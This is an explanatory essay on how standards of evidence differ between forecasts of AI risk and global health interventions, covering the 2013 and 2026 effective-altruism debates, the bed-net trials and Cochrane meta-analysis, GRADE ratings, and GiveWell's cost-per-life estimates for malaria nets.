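# Evidence standards for technology forecasts and for global health interventions

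## What is being compared

A standard of evidence is a rule, usually unwritten, about how much and what kind of support a claim needs before someone believes it or acts on it. Donors and governments apply such rules whenever they divide money between causes. For example, a donor with $10,000 could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which keep malaria-carrying mosquitoes off people while they sleep. Researchers have tested nets in more than twenty randomised trials, which assign a treatment by chance so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. The donor could instead fund research and policy work that aims to lower the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, but no trial can test whether that catastrophe is coming.

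Should she ask the AI project for the kind of evidence that bed nets have, and what should she do if it has none? Governments face the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may arrive too late to be useful. Yet governments must set priorities, and they give little thought to some conceivable risks, such as an alien invasion.

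### Terms

Evidence, in the broad sense, is any observation that should change how confident someone is in a claim. Trial results, death registers, trend lines, and the opinions of people who have often been right are all evidence, but they justify changes of different sizes. Some writers use the word only for rigorous studies that other researchers have checked, and much of the 2026 argument described below depended on that narrower usage.

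A prior is the probability, or range of values, that someone assigns before seeing a particular piece of evidence. People often base it on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If a charity claims to save a life for $500, a donor can ask how similar claims held up when they were checked. Claims about AI have no agreed reference class, and someone who groups them with past prophecies of upheaval will start with a lower prior than someone who groups them with steam power and electricity.

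The burden of proof concerns which side must supply evidence, and how much, given how likely the claim looked at the start. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities based on the strength of their evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but thinks the claim that transformative AI will arrive within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. He has in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology.

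Believing a claim and acting on it call for different standards of evidence. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, gives the example of a $2 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion. The expected winnings are $1,000, so the ticket is a bargain by this measure, even though the buyer should be almost certain that she will win nothing. But the calculation requires a known probability, and nobody knows the probability for AI.

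### Forecasts, interventions and the four claims

"AI will transform the world by 2040" is a forecast, and the only direct way to test it is to wait. "Nets prevent deaths from malaria" is a claim about an intervention. It is about the difference between what happens with nets and without them. Researchers can test it today by giving nets to randomly chosen villages and comparing deaths there with deaths in the other villages.

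People who set the trials of nets beside the forecasts of AI are therefore comparing answers to different questions. The donor who buys nets also relies on a forecast, namely that malaria will still be common where and when the nets go up. The donor who pays for AI safety work also relies on a claim about an intervention, namely that the work will make the catastrophe less likely. Each case becomes easier to inspect when one splits it into four claims: how large the problem is or will be, whether the proposed action reduces it, whether somebody can deliver the action, and what would happen without it. Roughly,

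good done = S × r × d × c

where S is the harm to be expected if nobody acts, r the share of it that the action would remove if carried out as planned, d the share of the plan that gets carried out, and c the share of the result that would not have come about anyway. Because the terms multiply, a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, and strong evidence about S does nothing to repair ignorance about r. For AI work r might even be negative, since a well-meant policy or research programme can backfire.

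Experiments can test some parts of the AI case. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI could help novices do biology laboratory work they could not otherwise do. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, cautioned that this trial addressed only one route to harm. A study of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

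| Claim | Malaria nets | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the problem, or how large will it be? | Counts and surveys of cases and deaths, with statistical models to fill the gaps | Trends in what AI models can do, forecasting models, expert judgement, argument; trials of single steps, such as the one METR discusses |
| Does the action reduce it? | Randomised trials | Experiments on present systems; argument and analogy for future ones |
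| Can somebody deliver it? | Distribution records; household surveys of who has a net and sleeps under it | Records of research published, staff hired and rules adopted, with no agreed measure of how these affect the risk |
| What would happen without it? | Other funders' plans; malaria trends in the region; judgement | Judgement about what companies, governments and other donors would do |

Randomised trials are the main support in only one of the eight cells. Even for nets, estimates of the problem's size come from counting and modelling, and estimates of what other funders would have done rest largely on judgement. The columns still differ greatly because the evidence for nets includes feedback, so a charity that fails to deliver can find out within a year or two. A group working on AI risk can confirm that it published a paper but may never learn whether the paper made anyone safer.

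### The exchange of 2013

Peter Wildeford wrote his essay while living in Oxford, then a centre of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many people around him thought that preventing human extinction was the best cause. Wildeford agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but he doubted that they can do so reliably. He proposed to keep giving to GiveWell's top charities except where a donation would buy information about what works.

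Wildeford's main reason was the poor record of common sense. The Even Start Family Literacy Program in the United States seemed certain to help children read, but evaluation found no effect. GiveWell first estimated that the charity VillageReach saved a life for under $1,000, and later was unsure whether it had any impact at all. GiveWell also found five spreadsheet errors behind a published estimate that deworming cost $3.41 per year of healthy life gained, and the corrected figure was $326.43. Wildeford argued that if estimates fail this badly where somebody can check them, we should expect worse where nobody can. He cited the psychologist James Shanteau's finding that experts judge well when their subject is stable and they get feedback, and badly when it involves changing human behaviour and they get none.

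Wildeford added that several human biases favour speculative causes. People overrate their control over events and are drawn to grand projects. They also overestimate the chance that a long chain of events will succeed. Ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, all succeed only about 35% of the time. He conceded that other biases, such as a dislike of ambiguity and a reluctance to take absurd-sounding ideas seriously, push people away from such causes. But he expected the errors in favour to be larger because there is a lack of feedback to correct them.

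Suppose a lottery charges $2 for a chance at $100 and does not state the odds, though you know they lie somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. The expected result is anything from a loss of $1.33 to a gain of $8. Wildeford found this bet unappealing and thought speculative causes offered the same one. Someone who strictly follows expected value and treats every chance in that range as equally likely would play, since the average gain is about $3.33. The example therefore shows where Wildeford's intuition departed from expected value, but does not refute it. Defenders of speculative causes often answered that their estimates could be a thousand times too high and still justify the money. Wildeford replied with the example of the rating agency Moody's, which for a time raised its default probabilities for top-rated securities by half to be on the safe side. Defaults turned out to be two hundred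 times as frequent as the agencies had claimed.

In a second post, Wildeford asked what it would take to prove a speculative cause. He treated proof as a matter of degree and suggested measurements that particular organisations could make, such as outside reviews by AI experts for a group working on AI safety. In the third, *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes*, he withdrew the idea that a cause has to cross some fixed threshold of evidence. He now favoured continuing to use expected-value calculations self-critically, and he wanted donors facing great uncertainty to seek information before impact. Gathering information also takes resources, so a twenty-third trial of bed nets would have to test something more specific than whether nets work. He stopped giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, and planned to save his donations for chances to learn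 more.

A commenter on that post asked whether the distinction between "proven" and "unproven" still held for surveys of the sky for asteroids, since the case for them is straightforward but no randomised trial will ever support it. Carl Shulman, another participant, answered that astronomers had already tracked all the asteroids of the size that killed the dinosaurs and more than 90% of those a kilometre across, which left little for a donor to fund. That settles where the next dollar should go, but it doesn't refute the commenter's point, since astronomers had built a good case for the surveys without a trial. Wildeford agreed with Shulman and added that he had never meant to trust only randomised trials. He thought there might well be projects against extinction risks that people understood well enough to fund, but he did not yet know which they were.

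Others in the same circle also changed their minds. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky reported that his views had changed dramatically on the importance of risks from advanced AI and on how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops when assessing a project. In 2024, a reader returning to Wildeford's first post noted that Wildeford now ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and asked when and why he had changed his mind.

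### The forum debate of January 2026

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026) revived the dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It criticized the increasingly common predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can) is close.

The post objects to arguments in the form of a story because another writer can always give the story a different ending. It also objects to forecasting models built for the occasion, and compares them with the budgets politicians in the poster's home city draw up for railway projects, where supporters and opponents each adjust the passenger numbers until they get the result they want. Its example of both faults is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress with forecasting models attached. Its remaining complaint is "evidence mismatch", the use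 of evidence for one thing as evidence for another. For example, METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on how long they take skilled humans, and forecasters extrapolate the trend. According to the post, those tasks cover a limited domain, much of it programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress there may not carry over to other work.

The post also rejects the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a panel of experts. The report says that early measures may prove useless, while measures that wait for stronger evidence may come too late. The poster would accept general crisis preparation like Finland's, with AI among the threats, but would require far more evidence for drastic action aimed specifically at AI.

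One commenter complained that the post itself based its case against *AI 2027* on two blog posts and some general suspicions. Another agreed that advocates of short timelines had oversold their methods, but asked for a neutral test of what counts as evidence. This commenter argued that peer review could hardly be that test, since so many peer-reviewed findings have failed to replicate. The commenter also argued that METR's tasks shouldn't be dismissed merely for being a stand-in for real work, since medical researchers learn from animals and cell cultures that are imperfect stand-ins for patients. The poster replied that peer review only filters out the worst papers, that the real test is whether a study holds up to criticism after publication, and that a replication of METR's results with better methods would be welcome. Some commenters agreed with the poster. One, with experience in academia,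 said that a striking result there prompts many attempts to check it, and that hardly anyone in AI safety had tried to check METR's results.

The longest exchange was about where a donor should give. The poster held that money should go to a cause with evidence behind it over one without. The commenter who had asked for a neutral test replied that having better evidence about global health is not the same as having good evidence that it is the better use of money, because that comparison must account for the uncertainty on both sides. A stock that will return between 1% and 2%, for example, isn't better than one that will return between 0% and 10% just because its return is more certain. Both agreed that uncertain estimates should be discounted, but they disagreed about evidence that falls short of high-quality, well-tested studies. The commenter would give it some weight, and the poster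 almost none, arguing that creationists can also produce "limited evidence" and that the word "evidence" loses its meaning without a minimum standard.

### Positions in the dispute

The poster of 2026 speaks for a single standard: every cause must clear the same bar, and money goes to those that do.

Others would match the standard of evidence to the kind of claim, so that a drug needs a trial and a prediction of an asteroid's path needs observations and mechanics. This would not necessarily make the standard easier to meet for forecasts about AI. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that forecasts of unique, rare or distant events should not inform policy unless the system is "purely physical". That rule would allow forecasts about asteroids but not about AI. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) disagrees and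 argues that probabilities for such events can help policymakers.

The commenter who argued for weighing all the evidence, and Wildeford by his third post, come close to a different view. On this view, the rule of inference is the same in every field: start from a prior and update it as far as the evidence warrants, whether that evidence is a trial or a trend line. The threshold for action varies with how much harm an error in either direction would do.

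Participants on every side also accuse one another of applying their standards selectively. The essayist Scott Alexander called this an "isolated demand for rigor". Alexander (2014), in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, describes a science official who rejects a series of ever better studies supporting the minimum wage, each time with a sound objection, and then accepts a nonsignificant trend from six restaurants in Ohio because it points the other way. His bias is visible only when one compares how he treats both sides. Alexander's other case involves malaria charity. The journalist Matt Yglesias had opposed humanitarian air strikes because the money would do more good at GiveWell's top-rated charity, which then worked on malaria prevention. Alexander replied that Yglesias would never ask public broadcasting to pass that test, and that no existing government programme could.

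The charge of using a double standard can apply to either side of the AI dispute. It applies to a donor who turns down AI safety work because no trial supports it, then gives to her old university. It also applies to an advocate who accepts a rough model that puts AGI three years away but picks apart an equally rough one that puts it thirty years away. A donor who believes in a single standard can avoid the charge only by applying that standard to everything she funds. A donor who varies the standard by type of claim has to justify each choice before she knows which causes will pass.

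## How randomised trials show that a health programme works

A health worker who hands out mosquito nets and sees fewer children die the following year can't tell whether the nets were the reason. The rains may have been poor, or a clinic may have opened nearby. Comparing families who own nets with families who don't would help little, because families who buy nets may also be richer and live closer to a doctor. She needs to know how many of the same children would have died without nets, which nobody can observe. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that the comparison group in a randomised trial stands in for this unobserved case.

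### What the lottery achieves

The trial that carries the most weight in the evidence on nets took place in western Kenya, beside Lake Victoria, between 1997 and 1999. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) describes its design. The researchers held a public lottery among 221 villages, with a representative of each village choosing a sealed envelope. About half the villages got nets treated with the insecticide permethrin, and the rest got none. The researchers then took regular censuses for two years and counted deaths among about 18,500 children aged one month to five years.

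Because the envelopes alone determined which villages got nets, nothing about a village could affect which group it was in. Rich villages and villages near a swamp were as likely to be in one group as the other. The same holds for differences that nobody thought to measure. A researcher who compares net owners with non-owners can adjust for wealth and schooling, but has to hope that nothing else matters. With enough villages, random assignment roughly evens out all these differences. In a similar trial in northern Ghana, with 96 groups of family compounds, the child death rate before the nets arrived was 23.0 per 1,000 a year in one half and 23.5 in the other. If the death rates in two such halves later differ by more than chance can explain, the nets are the only good explanation.

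In many drug trials, patients don't know whether they got the drug or a dummy pill. Researchers testing bed nets could seldom arrange this, since people can see whether they have a net. Pryce and colleagues thought this mattered little for deaths, which don't depend on a parent's opinion of nets. They worried more about self-reported fevers, and rated five Latin American trials at high risk of bias for relying on them.

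### Why researchers randomise villages and not children

Treated nets kill mosquitoes, so they can also protect people nearby who don't have nets. *The fabric of life*, an article on the history and future of mosquito nets, reports that in a trial in western Kenya the benefit reached neighbouring places without nets. If researchers gave nets to every second child in a village, the other children would share some of the protection, and the comparison would understate the nets' effect. Assigning whole villages to receive nets or go without keeps most of the protection inside the group that got them. Some still reaches villages without nets, so the Kenyan trial may understate the effect too.

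This design has a statistical cost. Children in one village share the same mosquitoes, rains and clinic, so a hundred children from one village tell researchers less than a hundred children from a hundred villages. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of children per village and ρ, the intracluster correlation, says how alike children in the same village are, from 0 (no more alike than children from different villages) to 1 (identical). The margin of error grows by the square root of D. With 100 children per village and a ρ of only 0.01, D is 1.99 and the margin of error is 41% wider than if the researchers had drawn the children one by one. Pryce and colleagues made this correction wherever the original researchers had not. They also excluded four studies that had only one group of villages per treatment, because any difference between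 two places would then look like an effect of nets.

### Pooling the trials

Pryce and colleagues wrote their review for Cochrane, an organisation that collects and grades medical evidence. They found 23 trials, which ran between 1987 and 2001 and enrolled more than 275,000 people. Twelve took place in sub-Saharan Africa, six in Latin America, four in Cambodia, Myanmar and Thailand, and one in Pakistan. About half compared treated nets with no nets, and the others compared them with untreated nets. Only five compared child deaths with treated nets and with no nets, so the claim that nets save lives is based on fewer than the full 23 trials.

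The reviewers express each result as a rate ratio, the death rate in places with nets divided by the death rate in places without them. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.83 means that the rate was 17% lower with nets. A risk ratio is the same comparison made with the share of people who died, and for rare events the two nearly coincide. Each ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval. If researchers could rerun a trial many times and work out an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. When an interval includes 1, chance alone could plausibly have produced the difference. Pryce and colleagues report these results for child deaths from all causes:

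| Trial | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Weight in the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan coast | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.92 | 6.4% |
| Northern Ghana | 0.83 | 0.69 to 1.00 | 14.6% |
| Western Kenya | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.92 | 65.7% |
| Burkina Faso (treated curtains) | 0.85 | 0.70 to 1.03 | 13.2% |
| Myanmar | 1.31 | 0.09 to 18.98 | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.83 | 0.77 to 0.89 | 100% |

A meta-analysis combines such results into a weighted average. It uses the logarithm of each ratio, so that a halving and a doubling of the death rate lie equally far from no effect:

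ln(pooled ratio) = Σ wᵢ ln(ratioᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

SE is the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved a result. It was 0.044 in western Kenya and 0.142 on the Kenyan coast, which gives weights of about 517 and 50. The western Kenya trial therefore had two-thirds of the total weight. The reviewers used a version of the method that also allows for real differences between places, but the five trials' results were so similar that the estimate of those differences was zero.

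The trials in Ghana and Burkina Faso would not have convinced a strict reader by themselves, because their confidence intervals reach 1. But their estimates are almost the same as the one from western Kenya, only less precise. Someone who counted the five trials as two successes and three failures would have missed this similarity.

Turning the ratio into lives requires a baseline death rate. In the review, 37.8 of every 1,000 children aged 1 to 59 months died each year without nets. With nets the figure would be

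37.8 × 0.83 = 31.4

so nets avert 37.8 − 31.4 = 6.4 deaths a year per 1,000 children, or one for about every 156 children covered for a year. The same sum with the two ends of the confidence interval gives 4.2 and 8.7. The review's headline figure is 5.6 because it includes older children, who die less often.

"Covered" here means living in a place that got nets, though not everyone there slept under one. In western Kenya about two-thirds of people did. In Ghana use was 97% in the first six months of the trial and 50% in the last six. The 6.4 deaths averted already reflect these lapses, so the figure needs no correction for a programme where people use nets about as often. The effect should be smaller if people use them less.

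### GRADE

Pryce and colleagues rate the result on child deaths as high-certainty evidence under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how far readers can trust a body of medical evidence. GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. "High" means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, while "low" means that it may be substantially different. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, so they can be sure that nets prevent deaths but unsure how nets affect one of the malaria parasites.

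Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons, and the net review covers all five.

| Reason for marking down | What it means | How it arose for nets |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The studies had flaws in design or conduct | Unblinded participants might report fevers differently; no mark-down, as the reviewers thought a serious effect unlikely |
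| Inconsistency | The studies disagree | Effects on anaemia varied in size; no mark-down, as all five trials found an improvement |
| Indirectness | The people, treatment or outcome differ from those of interest | Most data on cases of vivax malaria came from two refugee camps in Pakistan; down one level |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval is too wide | Deaths with treated nets against untreated nets: ratio 0.67, interval 0.36 to 1.23; down one level |
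| Publication bias | Disappointing studies stay unpublished | Each analysis had fewer than ten trials, too few for the usual check |

The comparison with untreated nets shows why the confidence interval matters. Treated nets cut deaths by an estimated 33% compared with untreated nets but by only 17% compared with no nets. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that an untreated net is worse than none. But the 33% figure comes from two trials with few deaths, and its interval easily includes reductions small enough to avoid that conclusion.

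Reviewers can also raise their rating of observational evidence. *Impact of low-dose aspirin on maternal haemoglobin levels during pregnancy*, a 2026 plan for a review that uses GRADE, lists three grounds for doing so. The first is a very large effect. The second is a dose-response relationship, where more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, as when child deaths fall further in districts where more families own nets. The third is that any remaining bias would have hidden the effect rather than created it. For example, if a charity gave nets only to the poorest families and their children still died less often than their neighbours' children, poverty could not explain the difference.

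### Resistance and the short run

The mosquitoes have changed since the trials ended in 2001. All the nets in the review were treated with pyrethroids, then the only class of insecticide considered safe enough for people to sleep beside, and 27 countries had reported mosquitoes resistant to them. GRADE treats this as a question of indirectness, because results from one population of mosquitoes are being applied to another. Pryce and colleagues considered marking the evidence down but decided against it. They cited an earlier review of mosquito studies, which found that treated nets' advantage over untreated nets in killing mosquitoes shrinks modestly as resistance rises but doesn't disappear. They also had one trial from a place with high resistance, Ivory Coast in 1999 and 2000. About 90% of the resistance-gene copies in one of the two main mosquito species there were of the resistant form,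 but nets still cut malaria cases by 57%, more than in any other trial of that outcome.

That trial is weak support. Its interval runs from a 26% to a 75% reduction, the other main species was still susceptible, and the result is for malaria cases, not deaths. The reviewers wrote that they would keep their rating until somebody showed that resistance was weakening the nets' effect on health, which puts the burden of proof on doubters. A reader who expects an insecticide to do less against insects that can survive it could reasonably put the burden on the other side and rate the evidence as moderate.

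Later trials partly support the doubters. Manufacturers now sell nets that add piperonyl butoxide, a chemical that blocks the enzymes some resistant mosquitoes use to break down pyrethroids. In trials in Tanzania and Uganda, fewer children carried malaria parasites where families had these nets than where they had standard ones. Other nets add a second insecticide, chlorfenapyr, and in trials in Tanzania and Benin, children with these nets had substantially fewer cases of malaria than children with pyrethroid-only nets. So resistance had probably made the older nets less effective. The trials don't show how many deaths any net now prevents compared with no net, because every group had nets. Researchers could hardly withhold nets from villages today, so estimates of lives saved will probably keep relying on trials from the 1990s.

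The trials were also short. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) notes that most lasted between six months and two years. Children who get fewer infections may build up immunity more slowly, and a trial that stops after two years would miss any deaths that nets only postponed. Trials this short also cannot measure the effects of a child's survival over decades. Nor did they test nets as families use them now, because study teams typically dipped the nets in fresh insecticide every six months, whereas today's nets are meant to last for several years without it.

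### Whether a result holds elsewhere

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that people read too much into trials. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, a 2025 article on trial design, summarises their case. Random assignment balances the groups only on average over many repetitions, so any single trial may be unbalanced, especially a small one. For example, in a net trial in Tanzania that assigned 122 children individually, 54% of the children in one group carried malaria parasites before the trial began, against 65% in the other. Deaton and Cartwright add that an unbiased method can still give an imprecise answer. The evidence on child deaths stands up fairly well to both objections, since it comes from several hundred villages and other clusters and its pooled interval is narrow.

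Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a trial measures an average effect among its participants, and that average depends on circumstances the trial doesn't record as part of the treatment. Suppose malaria plays a part in a third of child deaths in one district, and nets prevent half of those. Total deaths fall by a sixth, which is close to what the trials found. In another district malaria plays a part in only a tenth of deaths, so the same nets, working equally well, cut total deaths by 5%. If 15 children per 1,000 die each year there, nets avert fewer than one death per 1,000 instead of 6.4. The first trial was sound, but anyone who applied its ratio of 0.83 to the second district would overstate the benefit more than threefold, even with the correct local death rate. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that a trial result can support a prediction elsewhere only when combined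 with knowledge of why the treatment works and whether the conditions it needs are present.

Researchers can measure how much effects vary in practice. The economist Eva Vivalt founded AidGrade, a non-profit that gathers results from studies of development programmes, and she describes the data she collected through it in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* (Vivalt 2015) notes that even similar programmes in similar settings can have different results. It cites a study by Bold and colleagues that tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts in Kenya. Pupils' scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) reports a similar pattern in her larger data set. Effects varied a great deal from study to study, and programmes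 run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for the size of the studies.

An earlier draft of that paper reported that after one positive and statistically significant result, there was a 61% chance that the next study of the same programme and outcome would find no significant effect. A forum post with the same title quoted this figure. It is weaker evidence of variation than it seems, because small studies often miss significance even when the effect is the same everywhere. The trial in western Kenya was significant and the one in Burkina Faso was not, yet their ratios were 0.84 and 0.85. Vivalt's findings about the size of effects and about who runs the programme are better evidence that results fail to carry over.

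Defenders of trials mostly accept that the problem is real. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2023 guide to trial statistics, says that random assignment justifies some inferences and not others. The defenders reply that every study has this problem. An observational study of one district also leaves open what would happen in the next, and it adds a doubt about whether the nets caused the difference. Economists who run trials, such as Rachel Glennerster, also advise splitting a programme into steps and asking which of them depend on the place, rather than asking whether the whole result carries over. For nets, a health ministry can find out from local data how many children die of malaria, whether families will hang the nets, and which insecticides still kill the mosquitoes. It needs the trials only for the step that varies least, the protection a working net gives to people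 exposed to malaria. Vivalt's results give this approach some support, since the variation shrank appreciably once she accounted for the studies' characteristics.

For nets, there is also evidence on whether the trial results carried over to national programmes. Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011), in *Net Benefits*, analysed household surveys from many countries and found that wider ownership of nets was associated with substantially lower child mortality and fewer infections. In a commentary, Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, concluded that the programmes had achieved the results expected from the trials. The surveys are observational and would start at "low" under GRADE, because households with nets may have been healthier for other reasons. The trstrial results make that explanation less likely, since nets lowered child deaths by a similar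 proportion when they were assigned at random.

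## From a trial result to a cost per life saved

Trial results alone aren't enough to work out what a $10,000 donation for nets will achieve. That also depends on what it costs to get a child under a net, how many children die of malaria where the nets go, and whether somebody else would have paid for them. GiveWell combines the trial results with these factors in a cost-effectiveness estimate, a calculation of how much good a given sum buys. GiveWell (2026) estimated a cost of $3,700 per life saved for a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) to deliver nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

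### From malaria cases to malaria deaths

GiveWell takes the 45% fall in malaria cases from the Cochrane review and applies it to the local death rate from malaria, instead of using the review's 17% fall in all child deaths. This partly meets Deaton and Cartwright's objection, because a district with little malaria gets a smaller estimate of deaths prevented.

GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives the steps for Uganda. Only about 70% of people in the trials used their nets, so the effect on someone who does use one should be larger, 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.64. GiveWell then takes off 11% for insecticide resistance, 5% because published studies tend to overstate effects, and 5% for remaining differences between the trials and today's campaigns:

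0.64 × 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

The trials measured the 45%, but the 11% comes from a model. GiveWell took laboratory tests of how many wild mosquitoes the insecticide still kills and assumed that 27% of a net's protection comes from the netting itself. It concluded that standard nets had lost 45% of their effectiveness in Uganda, and newer nets with piperonyl butoxide only 4%. It expected the newer nets to outperform standard ones in 82% of the country, so the average loss is 0.82 × 4% + 0.18 × 45%, or about 11%. The two 5% cuts are judgements, and so is the assumption that deaths fall by the same proportion as cases. Two trials give that assumption some support, because they found that severe malaria fell by 44%, with an interval from 18% to 62%.

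### The estimate for Ituri

A net is cheap, but many nets go unused and most people under them are not small children. In Uganda a delivered net cost $4.25, people used 63% of nets, 1.8 people slept under each, and 17% of the population was under five. The cost per young child under a net was therefore 4.25 / (0.63 × 1.8 × 0.17), or about $22. For Ituri the figure is $24, and the rest of the calculation runs:

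$9.6 million / $24 = 400,000 children under five reached

400,000 × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 300,000 who would not have had a net anyway

300,000 × 1.5 years × 0.011 × 0.50 ≈ 2,500 deaths averted

$9.6 million / 2,500 ≈ $3,800 per death averted

Here 0.011 is the yearly death rate from malaria and 0.50 is the nets' effect on it. The grant pays only for delivery, because an earlier grant bought the 4.4 million nets. GiveWell counts the full cost of the net and its delivery for each child, so it credits this grant with only its share of the children.

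GiveWell measures how much good a programme does per dollar as a multiple of a benchmark, which it originally set at the value of giving cash to poor households. It puts the Ituri grant at 16 times the benchmark, or "16x". For each input in the table, staff gave a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. The table shows what the 16x estimate would become if that input alone were at either end of its range. The last column classifies each input by its main source.

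| Input | Best guess | Range | Resulting multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21x to 13x | Measured costs and surveys, with judged corrections |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18x to 14x | Modelled from sparse surveys |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11x to 21x | Modelled from field studies of worn nets |
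| Yearly malaria death rate under five | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6x to 25x | Modelled |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13x to 19x | Measured in trials, then adjusted by model and judgement |
| Other benefits and drawbacks | +53% | +42% to +63% | 15x to 17x | Judged |
| Factors specific to the charity | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11x to 21x | Judged |
| Other funders' responses | −4% | −6% to −1% | 15x to 16x | Judged |

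The estimate is more sensitive to the number of children who die of malaria than to how well nets work. Records of causes of death are unreliable in the countries where malaria is common, so researchers fill the gaps with models. For the DRC as a whole, GiveWell averages three estimates of the share of children who die before age five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%). It attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria and adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, which brings malaria's share to 56%.

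GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), its summary of a later and much larger grant, says this share could be off by 30% in either direction. It cites a study in Sierra Leone where doctors took tissue samples after death and found that malaria had contributed to 43% of 294 child deaths. GiveWell's own estimate for Sierra Leone is also 56%, so the results confirm that malaria is a major cause of child deaths but suggest that the estimate is high. The choice of model can matter even more. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, the report on a grant from December 2024, says the estimate for Chad rose by 72% when GiveWell stopped relying almost entirely on one source of mortality data.

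### Value judgements

Nets also save some older people and may raise the incomes of children who avoid malaria. To add these benefits together, GiveWell gives each a moral weight. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, averting the death of a child under five as 116, and averting the death of someone older as 73. At $3,800 per death, a dollar buys 116 / 3,800 ≈ 0.031 units of value, about nine times what it buys at the benchmark. Deaths of young children make up 63% of the benefits that GiveWell models, so the total is 9 / 0.63 ≈ 14 times the benchmark. The remaining adjustments, including a 1% deduction left out of the table, then give

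14.3 × 1.53 × 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 16

The final cost per life saved, $3,700, is close to the earlier $3,800 because two corrections nearly cancel. By the weights above, the grant also averts about 1,100 deaths among older children and adults, which lowers the cost per life. The last three adjustments raise it again by reducing the total number of deaths averted by 29%.

Higher incomes account for 21% of the modelled benefits. The evidence for this income effect comes from two studies of past antimalaria campaigns in the Americas and India, and in 2023 GiveWell discounted their combined result by 70%. The relative weights given to averted deaths and income are ethical judgments. Someone who agreed with GiveWell on all the facts but gave each averted death half as much weight relative to income would rate the grant at about 10x.

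### Other funders

GiveWell put the chance that someone else would have paid for the Ituri campaign at 5%, because cuts in American aid had left the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, short of money. In Uganda in 2023, GiveWell had deducted 32% for the spending that its grants might displace.

Displacement is harder to judge for GiveWell's largest grant, $276 million in May 2026 for nets across the DRC. The money will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects only 46 million additional nets to reach people. It assumes that the Global Fund, no longer needing to buy nets, will spend its $115 million on delivery. Each additional net therefore costs about $6. GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. It worries that other funders may give less to malaria once GiveWell dominates malaria funding in one country,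 and no trial has tested that. Its range for the grant's cost-effectiveness is 5.4x to 20.8x, and at the time it aimed to fund grants of 6x or more.

### Deworming

Intestinal worms infect hundreds of millions of children. A pill that kills most of the worms costs less than a test for them, so health workers often treat every child in a school. Nobody disputes that the pills kill worms, but people disagree about whether treating everyone makes children healthier, better educated or, eventually, richer.

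In *Worms* (2004), Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer reported a deworming trial in 75 primary schools in western Kenya. A charity began treating one group of schools in 1998, a second in 1999 and a third in 2001. The researchers assigned every third school on a list to the same group, which works about as well as a lottery unless the order of the list matters. Absence fell by about a quarter in treated schools. It also fell among untreated pupils, apparently because treated children spread fewer worms. Test scores didn't improve.

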